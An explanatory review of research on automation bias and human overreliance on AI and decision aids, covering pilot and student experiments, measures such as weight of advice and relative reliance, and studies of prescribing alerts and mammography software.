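In 2014, Casner and his colleagues published a study of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental work that the automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a moving map and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying also did worse at these tasks. The study had only 16 participants and did not control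 whose thoughts wandered, so it cannot show that inattention caused the difficulty. But it does show that pilots who can still fly by hand can lose some of the skill needed to recognise when to take over from the automation.

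## Why people accept automated advice without checking it

Most of the students and pilots in these experiments knew that their aids could fail, and they could see the readings that would have exposed a failure. Parasuraman and Manzey's review gives three main reasons why people might follow an aid anyway: checking takes effort, people may believe the machine is better at the job than they are, and they may treat it as a teammate who shares the responsibility. One person can have all three reasons at once, but they call for different remedies.

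### The cost of checking

Skipping a check is sometimes the right choice. Suppose an aid is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and each uncaught error adds ten minutes of rework. Catching every error would save an average of 30 seconds per case, so a check that takes a minute is not worth making.

Helena Vasconcelos and her colleagues argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of doing so. Their participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The researchers varied the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the AI's explanation and the payment for a correct answer, and all three affected overreliance. They suggested that explanations had failed to reduce overreliance in some earlier studies because the explanations did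 not make the AI's answer much easier to check. A maze is a favourable case for checking, however, because anyone who traces the route knows for certain whether it works, whereas a doctor who spends longer on a scan may still be unsure.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed an AI's suggestions for labelling data. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. This supports the effort explanation, but the extra effort was in fixing errors, not in finding them. Some participants may have noticed a wrong label and left it to avoid the work of replacing it, which would be overreliance but not automation bias.

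The effort explanation fits Skitka's student experiment less well. Students could check the aid just by glancing at another part of the screen, and those with the aid did not report putting in less effort than those without it. But each glance took their eyes off the moving target, which may have been enough to discourage checking.

### Faith in the machine and shared responsibility

In 2002 Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues compared how people used automated and human aids when trying to detect a target in pictures. Participants favoured the automated aid in questionnaires, but in practice they tended to rely on themselves and were more likely to neglect a useful automated aid than a useful human one. To explain this, the researchers proposed that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so a machine's mistakes stand out and reduce trust more than a person's would.

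If this is right, faith in machines leads to overreliance only until the user notices an error, and then it can lead to underreliance. But a user who has stopped checking may not notice one.

Skitka looked for evidence of faith in the machine by correlating the students' errors with their answers to a questionnaire. The correlations for 39 students who had the aid were:

| What the student reported | Correlation with omission errors | Correlation with commission errors |
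|---|---|---|
| The aid made responses more accurate | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| The aid allowed the student to off-load responsibility | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Estimated share of events the aid missed | –0.32 | –0.28 |
| Estimated share of wrong instructions | –0.35 | –0.44 |

The text of the NASA report contradicts this table. It says that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and that this is hard to reconcile with the first two rows. But the last two rows record how often students thought the aid was wrong, and their correlations are negative. So students who thought the aid erred more made fewer errors themselves, although the two correlations for missed events were not statistically significant. The text appears to treat a high estimate of the aid's errors as a high estimate of its reliability. Once this mistake is corrected, the rows are consistent, and students with a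 better opinion of the aid made more errors on every measure.

The strongest correlation, 0.66, concerns responsibility. People put in less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites a 1989 study in which people watched a screen for brief flashes, and those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone. If users think of an aid as another member of the group, they may loaf in the same way.

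The questionnaire is weak evidence for this, because "off-load responsibility for gauge events" could just mean letting the aid watch the gauges. A student who did so to save effort would also have agreed with the statement. Mosier and Skitka's finding that people who felt accountable checked the automation more is better evidence, but the effort explanation also predicts it, because someone who expects to answer for an error has more to gain from checking.

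### Attention and uneventful use

In Parasuraman and Manzey's integrated model, these causes all reduce the attention the user gives to information that would expose an error. The size of the reduction depends on the user's attitudes to technology and on the system's reliability and consistency. Workload, fatigue and motivation also affect how much attention the user has to spare. In the model, this lack of attention produces both omission and commission errors.

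The model also has a feedback loop. When a user skips a check and nothing bad happens, the user comes to see checks as unnecessary and skips more of them. Reliable aids strengthen this effect. If an aid errs once in 100 cases, a user who stops checking has about a 60 per cent chance of encountering no errors in the next 50 cases. Some errors will also have no visible consequences, and the user will count those cases as successes. Noticing a failure leads the user to resume some checking.

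This loop could explain how a careful person becomes careless without deciding to. It predicts that checking will keep declining over weeks or months of uneventful use, which a laboratory session of an hour or two cannot test. The rest of the model is hard to refute because it includes so many influences. For example, if a tired user with a reliable aid checks carefully, high motivation could explain it.

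### Unseen evidence or discounted evidence

Inattention may not explain every commission error. The pilots who shut down an engine after the false fire warning may have overlooked the normal readings, or they may have seen and discounted them. If they discounted them, a reminder to look would not help. Neither eye-movement records nor pilots' recollections are enough to establish which happened.

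Skitka tried to determine whether people discount evidence that contradicts the computer or usually fail to look for it. The study used written scenarios that showed everyone the contrary evidence, so a preference for the computer should persist under the first explanation and disappear under the second.

In the first scenario, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer advised shutting down engine 1, but the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices, which covered every combination of three reliability levels for the computer, the same three for the gauges, and a near or distant airport. The study's report gives the levels as 50, 80 and 90 per cent in some places, but puts the highest at 99 per cent in others. A choice scored +1 if it followed the computer and –1 if it followed the gauges.

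The average score was 0.01, so the students as a group had no preference for the computer. Most chose whichever source was more reliable, and the distance to the airport made no difference.

The students' average score was near zero, but their individual scores clustered around +0.33 and –0.33. This could mean that one group discounted the gauges and another discounted the computer, but both clusters could also consist of students who used the evidence sensibly and settled ties in a consistent way. The computer and the gauges were equally reliable in six of the 18 choices. A student who followed the more reliable source in the other 12 would score +0.33 by always choosing the computer in those six, or –0.33 by always choosing the gauges.

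The other two scenarios tested whether people prefer acting to doing nothing. In the earlier experiments, the aid's wrong advice was always to do something, while the gauges usually implied that the user should do nothing or something else. Some commission errors might therefore come from a preference for action and have little to do with computers. Skitka had the computer report a fault to half the participants while the gauges looked normal, and had the gauges show a fault to the other half while the computer reported none.

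In one of these scenarios, 69 students imagined driving home late when one source indicated an engine problem. They again showed no overall preference for the computer (average –0.01), but they tended to follow whichever source implied they should stop the car. That tendency disappeared when they would have had to stop in a dangerous part of town.

In the last scenario, 61 students decided whether to shut down a nuclear reactor that might be overheating. They chose a shutdown about 68 per cent of the time when the computer recommended it and about 69 per cent when the gauges indicated it (converted from average scores of 0.36 and –0.38), so the source of the warning made almost no difference. Students were especially likely to shut the reactor down when a mistake could release radioactivity.

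Acting on the less reliable source can be reasonable in the reactor case, though Skitka treats this action bias as a departure from rational choice because people sometimes did so. Suppose the computer is 80 per cent reliable and reports overheating, while the gauges are 90 per cent reliable and show nothing wrong. If there was a 50 per cent chance of overheating beforehand and the two sources err independently, the chance that the reactor is overheating is still about 31 per cent. It is reasonable to cut off power to thousands of homes for a few hours to avoid a risk of that size.

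She concluded from the three studies that people make commission errors because they fail to look for contrary evidence, not because they discount it. The scenarios do show that people can use such evidence when they have it. But the students read about the situation without time pressure, had no history with the computer, and knew exactly how reliable each source was. People might discount a gauge by underrating its reliability when nobody has stated it, which could not happen in these scenarios.

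Later work by Manzey and his colleagues found that failure to look only partly explains why people accept wrong advice. They recorded which readings people opened in a simulated control task before accepting a wrong diagnosis from an aid. Some had skipped readings that would have exposed the error, but others had opened everything they needed and still followed the aid. The second group may have discounted what they saw or looked without taking it in.

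### Counting the same evidence twice

The reactor calculation assumed that errors in the computer and the gauges were independent, but an aid often uses the same evidence as its user. A doctor who has read a blood test may feel more confident when an AI gives the same conclusion, even though the AI used only that test. Treating overlapping information as independent is called correlation neglect.

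Counting the same evidence twice can reverse a decision. Suppose a doctor starts from even odds that a patient has a disease. A blood test favours the disease by two to one, and her own examination counts against it by three to one, so the combined odds are two to three, a 40 per cent chance of disease. The AI has seen only the blood test and reports odds of two to one in favour. If the doctor mistakes this report for new evidence, she doubles the odds to four to three, or 57 per cent, and diagnoses the disease.

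Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when this error outweighs the benefit of having an AI. They define the value of information as the largest reduction in expected loss that a person could get by using it perfectly. The AI's marginal value is the value its information adds to the person's own. They subtract a penalty for the person's imperfect use of the AI, so assistance does harm when the penalty is larger than the marginal value.

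The result depends on the overlap, the share of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person knows. With little overlap, even a person who double-counts does better with the AI. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a sufficiently capable one improves them. With high overlap, it is always best for either the person or the AI to decide alone. In all three cases, if the AI keeps improving and people keep using it in the same way, the AI alone eventually does best. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) adds the user's level of trust to a similar model and finds that a more capable AI can make the team less accurate.

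These mathematical results are about people who neglect correlation and do not show how common such people are. Amin and colleagues take their evidence for the bias from earlier work, including a study of radiologists who used AI predictions and experiments by Enke and Zimmermann on how people combine several sources.

Correlation neglect also differs from the mistakes that attention explains. The doctor in the example looked at all the evidence and discounted none of it. Asking her to check the AI against the blood test would not help, because the AI based its answer on that test. In *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, an article from MIT's news office, Zewe (2026) describes a remedy for a radiologist who takes an AI's agreement as proof that a wrong diagnosis is right. The software could show how uncertain the AI is and prompt the radiologist to consult other sources.

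### Telling the explanations apart

Experimenters can separate some of these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If people accept advice to save effort, making it easier to check should reduce their errors whatever they think of the machine, as it did in the maze studies. If they defer because they think the machine is more capable, they should accept the same advice more readily when they believe it comes from a computer rather than a person. Dzindolet's participants said they preferred a computer's advice but did not act on that preference.

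The effect of shared responsibility is harder to isolate because people who are held accountable usually also face a penalty for mistakes, which gives them more reason to check. An experimenter would have to keep the penalty the same and change only who is said to be in charge.

To test for discounting, researchers could use a simulator to display the contrary readings right beside the aid's message, without stating how reliable they are, while the user is busy with other work. Errors should become rare if people had merely failed to look at the readings, and should persist if people discount what they see. To test for correlation neglect, researchers could tell some users which evidence the AI had used. If correlation neglect contributes to errors, these users should make fewer of them even if they look at the same information as before.

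A newer proposal is that people need less confidence to commit to an answer when one is available to them. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* reports experiments in which people with access to an AI almost stopped saying "I don't know". The researchers suggested this explanation, but their experiments did not establish it as the cause.

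## How overreliance is measured and told apart from sensible reliance

The easiest thing to count when measuring overreliance is agreement, the share of a person's final answers that match the aid's. But as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, agreement does not show whether the person followed the aid or reached the same answer independently. Many experimenters therefore use a procedure from research on human advisers, in which the participant answers alone, sees the advice and then answers again.

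### The measures and a worked example

Suppose a person uses an AI in 100 cases, and the AI is right in 80. Her first answer is right in 56 of those 80 cases and in 14 of the other 20. When she and the AI are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer, and she never changes an answer that matches the AI's.

| Who is right at first | Cases | What she does after the advice | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
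| Both | 56 | Keeps her answer | 56 |
| Only the AI | 24 | Adopts the AI's answer in 18 | 18 |
| Only the person | 14 | Keeps her answer in 7 | 7 |
| Neither | 6 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| All cases | 100 | | 81 |

With the advice, she corrects 18 of her errors and makes seven new ones, so her accuracy rises from 70 to 81 per cent. If she had always known whether to keep her own answer or follow the advice, she would have been right in 94 of the 100 cases.

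Researchers could describe her behaviour with any of these measures:

| Measure | How to calculate it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all cases | 87 ÷ 100 = 87% |
| Switch rate | Changes to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 25 ÷ 38 = 66% |
| Acceptance of wrong advice | Final answers that match wrong advice ÷ cases with wrong advice | 13 ÷ 20 = 65% |
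| Relative AI reliance | Errors corrected by right advice ÷ cases where only the AI was right at first | 18 ÷ 24 = 75% |
| Relative self-reliance | Right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases where only the person was right at first | 7 ÷ 14 = 50% |

Agreement is high mainly because 62 of the 87 matching answers already matched before she saw the advice. The rate of accepting wrong advice has a similar problem, since she had already made six of the 13 errors on her own. The switch rate leaves out these cases, but it doesn't distinguish switches to a right answer from switches to a wrong one.

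Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed the two relative measures in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. The measures exclude cases in which the person and the AI agree at first, because an observer cannot tell whose judgment the person is relying on. Schemmer and colleagues also argue that it matters ethically whether an AI led someone into an error or merely failed to prevent one. Relative self-reliance isolates the first kind of harm. In the example, the person gave up half of the right answers that the AI contradicted, although her overall accuracy improved by 11 points.

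Even this harm can look large or small depending on the denominator. The seven overturned answers are 50 per cent of the cases in which wrong advice could have misled her, but only 7 per cent of all cases. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found that 28 pathology experts abandoned a correct assessment after wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7 per cent. Comparing that figure with another study's requires knowing what each rate is a share of.

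### Numerical estimates

The pathologists were estimating the percentage of tumour cells in an image, and people often move only part of the way towards a numerical suggestion. Weight of advice measures how far they move:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

If a pathologist first estimates 40 per cent, the AI suggests 60 and she settles on 50, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The weight is negative if she moves away from the advice and greater than 1 if she moves past it. It is undefined if her first estimate equals the advice, and unstable when the two are close. For example, someone who starts at 59, receives advice of 60 and ends at 62 has a weight of 3.

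Researchers often replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. Rosbach and colleagues warn that this can conceal how strongly the advice affected people. They also describe an alternative that divides the size of the person's change by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the advice. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show the direction of the change. If the first estimate is 40 and the advice is 60, a person who moves to 45 and a person who moves to 30 both score 0.25.

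A weight of advice can also be judged too high only against a benchmark. According to earlier work cited by Rosbach and colleagues, a weight of 0.5 is generally reasonable for independent, well-intentioned advice, but people typically give it about 0.3. General practitioners who estimated cancer risk with an AI gave its advice a weight of 0.54. But equal weighting is best only if the adviser is about as accurate as the person. If both make independent, unbiased errors and the AI's are typically half as large, a weight of 0.8 minimises the average squared error, so a doctor who gave that AI a weight of 0.54 would be relying on it too little.

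### What a single score can hide

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can move in opposite directions. In an experiment reported in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants corrected more of their errors when the AI's explanations included examples than when they only highlighted influential features (0.3 to 32.9 per cent higher). However, participants who saw examples kept fewer of their right answers than those who had no explanation (1.0 to 24.6 per cent lower). Both estimates were imprecise, but the pattern suggests examples made the AI more persuasive whether it was right or wrong.

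A score that combines the two can improve for the same reason. If the person in the worked example took the AI's answer in half of all disagreements, whether it was right or wrong, she would get 75 answers right. If she took it every time, she would get 80, although she would be no better at recognising errors.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised participants' combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 points with another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations made participants somewhat more willing to follow the AI but did not measurably help them tell right advice from wrong.

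Questionnaires are a poor substitute for recording what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was only 0.43, so their answers accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in their behaviour.

Researchers may give the same behaviour different names. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* compares three schemes for classifying decisions. A person who starts with a wrong answer and then adopts correct advice shows "appropriate reliance" in one scheme, "correct AI reliance" in another and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third. The paper found little research on which scheme is valid across different kinds of task.

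Some proposed measures do not record reliance. In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, Di Santi and Florida (2026) define a dependency ratio as the AI's score alone divided by the score of the person and AI together. In the worked example it is 80 ÷ 81, or 0.99, which they would class as dominated by the AI. But a person who scored 81 without looking at the advice would have the same ratio. They also propose withdrawing the AI periodically and testing the person alone, which is more useful because it could reveal whether the person's ability is declining. They have tried these measures only in a computer simulation.

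### When it is sensible not to check

A person who copies every answer from a good aid will accept all of its errors, but copying may still be her best policy. Schemmer and colleagues cite a discussion of automation that is 99 per cent reliable at a task people get right half the time. If a person cannot tell in which cases the automation has erred, overriding it will lower her accuracy on average.

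If a check can reveal an error, it is worth making when

(1 − reliability) × chance of catching the error × loss from the error > cost of the check.

Suppose a check catches 90 per cent of errors, an uncaught error costs 100 and a check costs 2. With an aid that is 94 per cent reliable, each check prevents an average loss of 0.06 × 0.9 × 100 = 5.4, so it is worthwhile. With an aid that is 99 per cent reliable, a check prevents an average loss of only 0.9 and is not worthwhile. Checking breaks even at a reliability of about 97.8 per cent.

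This rule leads to too much checking if the person sometimes rejects correct advice after a check. In the 94 per cent case, suppose she rejects 4 per cent of the correct answers and each rejection also costs 100. The resulting average loss of 3.76 per check reduces the benefit to 1.64, which is less than the check costs.

The rule also treats all cases alike, but a user can often see that some are riskier. Suppose an aid makes ten errors in 1,000 cases, and eight of them fall among 100 cases that the user can recognise as difficult. Checking a difficult case prevents an average loss of 7.2, while checking any other case prevents an average loss of about 0.2. Because the aid is 99 per cent reliable overall, under the rule the user would not check every case, but the user should still check the difficult ones.

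Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki applied similar reasoning to complacency in 2000. An operator with several displays cannot watch them all at once, so she will miss some failures even if she looks at each one as often as she should. Moray and Inagaki therefore argued that a missed failure is not evidence of complacency. To show complacency, an investigator has to calculate how often the operator should look at each display (the optimal sampling rate) and then show that she looked less often.

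Bagheri and Jamieson, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to calculate such an optimum for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention between the tasks and applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. Participants who had constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention in ways that carried a higher penalty, but they became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that this improvement was inconsistent with complacency as the cause of the participants' poor monitoring.

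In Bagheri and Jamieson's model, the optimal strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas under the simple checking rule a more reliable aid deserves fewer checks. The two calculations deal with different problems, and the optimum can depend heavily on what the modeller includes. This makes the 1993 monitoring experiment harder to interpret. The participants whose automation consistently missed nearly half of all malfunctions should have been checking much more according to the simple rule, but in Bagheri and Jamieson's model that poor reliability would not by itself have required a different strategy.

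### Errors that a saving in effort does not explain

A stronger reply to the argument for rational deference is that people follow wrong advice even when checking it takes almost no effort. The students in Skitka's experiment could check their aid by looking at gauges on the same screen, but they missed many more unannounced events than students without an aid. Skipping the gauges could have been rational if it helped them keep their eyes on the moving target, but they did not track the target better than the students without an aid by a statistically significant amount.

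The time needed to check makes it even harder to defend the pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning. They could have looked at the other engine indications very quickly, and they said themselves that the message alone was not enough to act on. Some may have looked, though, and misread the indications.

The checking rule also assumes that the user knows the aid's reliability. In practice she has to learn it, and checking is one of the main ways to learn it. Suppose a software update lowers an aid's reliability from 99 to 94 per cent. With the figures used above, she should start checking, but if she has stopped altogether she may have no way of knowing about the change. So an occasional check can be worthwhile even when it is unlikely to catch an error.

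Finally, the person who decides whether to check may not be the one who suffers from an error. If a doctor saves a minute by accepting a diagnosis without checking it, the patient bears most of the risk. The doctor's decision may be rational given the workload but wrong once the patient's interests are considered. In experiments, an error usually has little consequence for the participant. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each correct decision on top of a fixed fee, so their participants had little financial reason to study each case carefully.

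### Too much reliance or reliance in the wrong cases

A person can follow an AI about as often as she should and still follow it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often a person follows the AI from whether she follows it in the right cases. It defines the level of reliance as the probability that a person takes the AI's answer when it differs from her own. It then compares her with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and chooses whichever of the two answers has the higher expected score.

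In the worked example, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The baseline is the better score of the person and the AI when each works alone, which is 80.
2. The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score. If the available information always reveals whose answer is right, this is 94. The most that collaboration can add is therefore 14.
3. The ideal decision-maker would take the AI's answer in 24 of the 38 disagreements. The person takes it in 25, so she over-relies by one case.
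4. An ideal decision-maker who had to take the AI's answer in 25 disagreements would make one error and score 93. The loss from relying too often is therefore 1 of the 14 available points, or 7 per cent.
5. The person actually scores 81. The remaining difference of 12 points, or 86 per cent of the available gain, is what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss, because she took the AI's answer in the wrong cases.

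This person's overall level of reliance is almost exactly right, so telling her to trust the AI less would be poor advice. She needs help recognising which of the AI's answers are wrong.

The separation also resolves an apparent contradiction in earlier research. When a person with an AI does better than she would alone but worse than the AI would alone, it seems she should have followed it more. Yet researchers who examine her errors often find that most came from accepting wrong advice. Suppose the person in the example had adopted right advice in 17 of 24 cases and kept her right answer in five of the 14 cases when the AI was wrong. She would have scored 78, two points below the AI, so copying every answer would have been better. But she would also have accepted wrong advice nine times and rejected right advice only seven times. Both results follow from her difficulty telling the AI's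 right answers from its wrong ones.

Guo and colleagues used their framework to reanalyse three earlier experiments. In one of them, Gagan Bansal and his colleagues had people answer questions from the American law school admission test with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People and the AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not help. Bansal's group suspected that explanations had led people to over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people accepted the AI's answers too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Accepting its answers in the wrong cases reduced their performance much more.

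In another of the experiments, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from also knowing the participants' answers. Such an experiment can show whether people accept good advice, but it gives them almost no opportunity to improve on it.

The framework's main weakness is that it may count errors no one could have avoided. If nothing distinguished the 14 cases in which only the person was right from the 24 in which only the AI was right, the best available policy would be to follow the AI every time, which would score 80. The benchmark of 94 and the "lost" 12 points would then be unattainable. Guo and colleagues mostly used an estimate that has this bias because it treats each case as unique and lets the ideal decision-maker know the correct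 answer. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases together.

Schemmer and colleagues use a simpler test, in which reliance is appropriate if the person and the AI together score higher than either alone. The person in the example passes with 81 against the AI's 80, although she gave up half of her right answers. If an AI is better than a person at a task and she can't detect its errors, her best policy is to copy all its answers. She would still fail the test, because she could only equal the AI's score. Schemmer and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only tasks in which people can detect a significant share of the AI's errors.

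### How planted errors affect the results

To measure how people respond to wrong advice, researchers must give them some. If an aid is 99 per cent reliable and each participant sees 20 cases, about 82 per cent of participants will see no errors. Most experimenters therefore plant far more errors than a useful aid would make, which affects how their results should be interpreted.

Schemmer and colleagues had participants judge hotel reviews with help from a program that was 86 per cent accurate, but selected 16 reviews for each participant so that the program was wrong about half of them. Among the 100 participants who saw no explanations, accuracy fell from 55.5 per cent before the advice to 53.9 per cent after it. They adopted the program's correct advice in 30 per cent of the cases where their first answer was wrong, and kept 72 per cent of their correct first answers when the program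 was wrong.

The program was slightly harmful in the experiment, but it would have helped participants if it had erred at its usual rate of 14 per cent. If they had responded to right and wrong advice as they did in the experiment, and had been equally good at reviews the program got right and reviews it got wrong, their accuracy would have risen from 55.5 to about 65 per cent. Copying every answer would have raised it to 86 per cent.

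When errors are common, participants may also notice several and start checking more, in which case the experiment will underestimate how often people accept errors from an aid that seldom makes any. This is less likely in Schemmer and colleagues' study, because participants got no feedback during the main task and were not told how accurate the program was. But participants who know they are in an experiment may expect some of the advice to be wrong, even if they have noticed no errors.

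Planting errors in half of the advice also changes which behaviour is sensible. A person who rejects half of a program's advice may be too cautious if the program is 86 per cent accurate, but reasonable if it is 50 per cent accurate. Schemmer and colleagues interpreted the 30 per cent adoption of correct advice as serious underreliance. That follows from their case-by-case definition, but participants who thought the program was no better than chance would have had little reason to change their answers.

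### How asking for a first answer affects behaviour

Most of the measures above require participants to answer before they see the advice, but this may change the behaviour researchers want to study. A participant who has to answer alone first has already done some of the searching that automation bias would replace. The experiment can then show how she weighs advice against her own view, but not whether she would have formed a view without being asked. She may also be reluctant to change an answer she has recorded.

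Researchers also try to reduce overreliance by having people give their own answer before they see the advice. This is one of several "cognitive forcing" techniques, which make people think before they accept advice. To the extent that it works, studies that measure overreliance this way will find less of it than exists among people who see the advice immediately.

In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, Riccardo Fogliato and his colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some participants saw the AI's prediction together with the defendant's profile, while others had to make their own prediction first. The researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Reliance may still have differed, because a person who resists all advice a little more will avoid some of the AI's errors but miss some of its corrections, and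 the two effects can cancel out.

Researchers can separate the two answers in time so that participants don't feel bound by the first. Rosbach and colleagues had pathologists assess the images alone and then, two weeks later, assess them again with the AI. But people don't always judge the same image the same way twice. Some pathologists might have changed a right answer to a wrong one after two weeks even without advice, and the study would have counted that as automation bias if the AI gave the same wrong answer. A control group that assessed the images twice without the AI would show how often people change right answers to wrong ones on their own.

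A change of answer after advice also doesn't show that the person deferred to a machine specifically, because people also defer to other people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) addressed this with a survey experiment on identifying military targets. Participants gave an initial answer, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. If people switch equally often for both advisers, their errors are evidence of a general willingness to take advice, and a remedy that concerns only machines would address only part of the problem.

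All the measures that distinguish good reliance from bad also require a right answer, and some requests for advice don't have one. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) raises this difficulty for personal and moral advice. A researcher can record that someone changed their mind about leaving a job after consulting a chatbot, but cannot classify the change as correcting an error or abandoning a right answer. The researcher could still examine whether the person considered the reasons for the advice. Earlier work cited in the paper found that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion.

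## Overreliance in prescribing, diagnosis and medical imaging

When a doctor orders a drug in a hospital, the prescribing program often checks the order and displays an alert if it finds a problem, such as a dangerous interaction with another drug. These alerts are among the decision aids clinicians encounter most often. Like cockpit warnings, they can be false or fail to appear. A patient may go without a necessary drug because of a false alert, or take a dangerous one because no alert appeared.

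### Prescribing alerts

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested both failures with 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student read nine short patient histories and prescribed a list of drugs for each on a simulated system. Every list contained one drug that was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated the danger as serious in five of the histories and potentially lethal in one.

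The program was off for three of the histories, and the students knew this. It correctly flagged the dangerous drug in another three. In the remaining three it missed the dangerous drug and wrongly flagged a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always check them against a drug reference built into the system.

| What the program did | Students who missed the dangerous drug | Students who withheld a safe drug |
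|---|---|---|
| Gave no alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Gave a correct alert | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Missed the danger and gave a false alert | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts prevented most omission errors. But when an alert failed to appear, students missed dangerous drugs far more often than they did with the program off. They also followed nearly two-thirds of the false alerts.

Whether such a program helps overall depends on how often it fails. A correct alert lowered the chance that a student would miss a dangerous drug by about 41 percentage points, and the absence of an alert raised it by about 29. If students behaved the same way whatever the program's accuracy, it would reduce omission errors as long as it flagged more than about 41 per cent of the dangerous drugs. The same calculation gave about 80 per cent for Skitka's flight simulation. Her students missed almost nothing without the aid,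 so it had few errors to prevent, whereas the medical students missed half of the dangerous drugs on their own.

Each false alert raised the chance that a patient would go without a needed drug by 57 percentage points, so a program that catches more dangers by giving more alerts could do more harm than good. However, working doctors often override alerts and may follow fewer false ones than these students did.

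The omission errors are harder to interpret because the missing alert and the false alert always came together. Students may have noticed that each list contained one dangerous drug. If so, a student who removed a safe drug after a false alert could have thought the problem solved and stopped looking. Some of the 77.8 per cent would then be due to the false alert, and a program that missed an alert without also giving a false one might do less harm.

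Interruptions and longer drug lists did not change how often students made errors after bad alerts. But the longer lists hardly raised the number of missed dangers even when the program was off, so they may not have been hard enough to test the effect of difficulty.

The system also recorded when students opened the drug reference. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) analysed these records and found that students who used the reference spent 34 per cent of their time reading it when they had no alerts, 18 per cent when the alerts were correct and 27 per cent when the alerts were wrong. Students who didn't open the relevant page made more errors. This supports the view that people use an aid instead of searching for themselves.

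Yet 45.9 per cent of the students who opened the page that contradicted a false alert still withheld the drug. Manzey and his colleagues had found the same behaviour in their simulated control task. Some of the students may have trusted the alert over the reference, although the researchers had told them to do the opposite. Others may have misread the page or failed to see how it applied to the patient. This is plausible, because 35 per cent of students missed a dangerous drug despite opening the right page when there were no alerts.

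### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Some breast screening software marks areas of a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, that may contain cancer. The person reading the mammogram then decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In a British trial of one such program, 50 readers examined 180 cases with and without its marks. The marks did not significantly change how many cancers the readers caught or how many healthy women they recalled.

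The program had missed only about 16 cancers in that trial, too few to show how readers behave when it fails. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled 60 new cases, 30 of them with cancer, for *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004). The program had missed 20 of the cancers, either leaving the mammogram unmarked or marking only the wrong areas.

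Twenty readers from the earlier trial examined these cases with the program's output and recalled 52 per cent of the cancers, compared with 76 per cent in that trial. The new cancers might have been harder to see, so the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers without the program's output. These readers recalled 68 per cent. The gap was wider for cancers on mammograms that the program had left unmarked, where readers recalled 46 per cent without the output and 21 per cent with it. After six senior readers re-examined the cancers, the researchers excluded six cancers that were probably invisible on a mammogram, which raised these figures to 54 and 33 per cent.

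The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Professional qualifications probably do not explain the gap, since 12 of the 20 readers with the program were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. However, the readers without the program also recalled slightly more of the correctly marked cancers and slightly more healthy women. Neither difference was statistically significant, but together they suggest that these readers may have been more willing to recall women in general. That could explain part of the gap, though not why it was widest where the program had left no marks.

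The readers had a reason to treat an unmarked mammogram as a good sign. The program was known for marking too much, with about two marks per case in earlier evaluations, so a mammogram without marks was unusual. In the new set, however, the program left unmarked a little over a quarter of the cancers and about the same share of the normal cases, so the absence of marks was almost uninformative. Some readers did not notice the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful.

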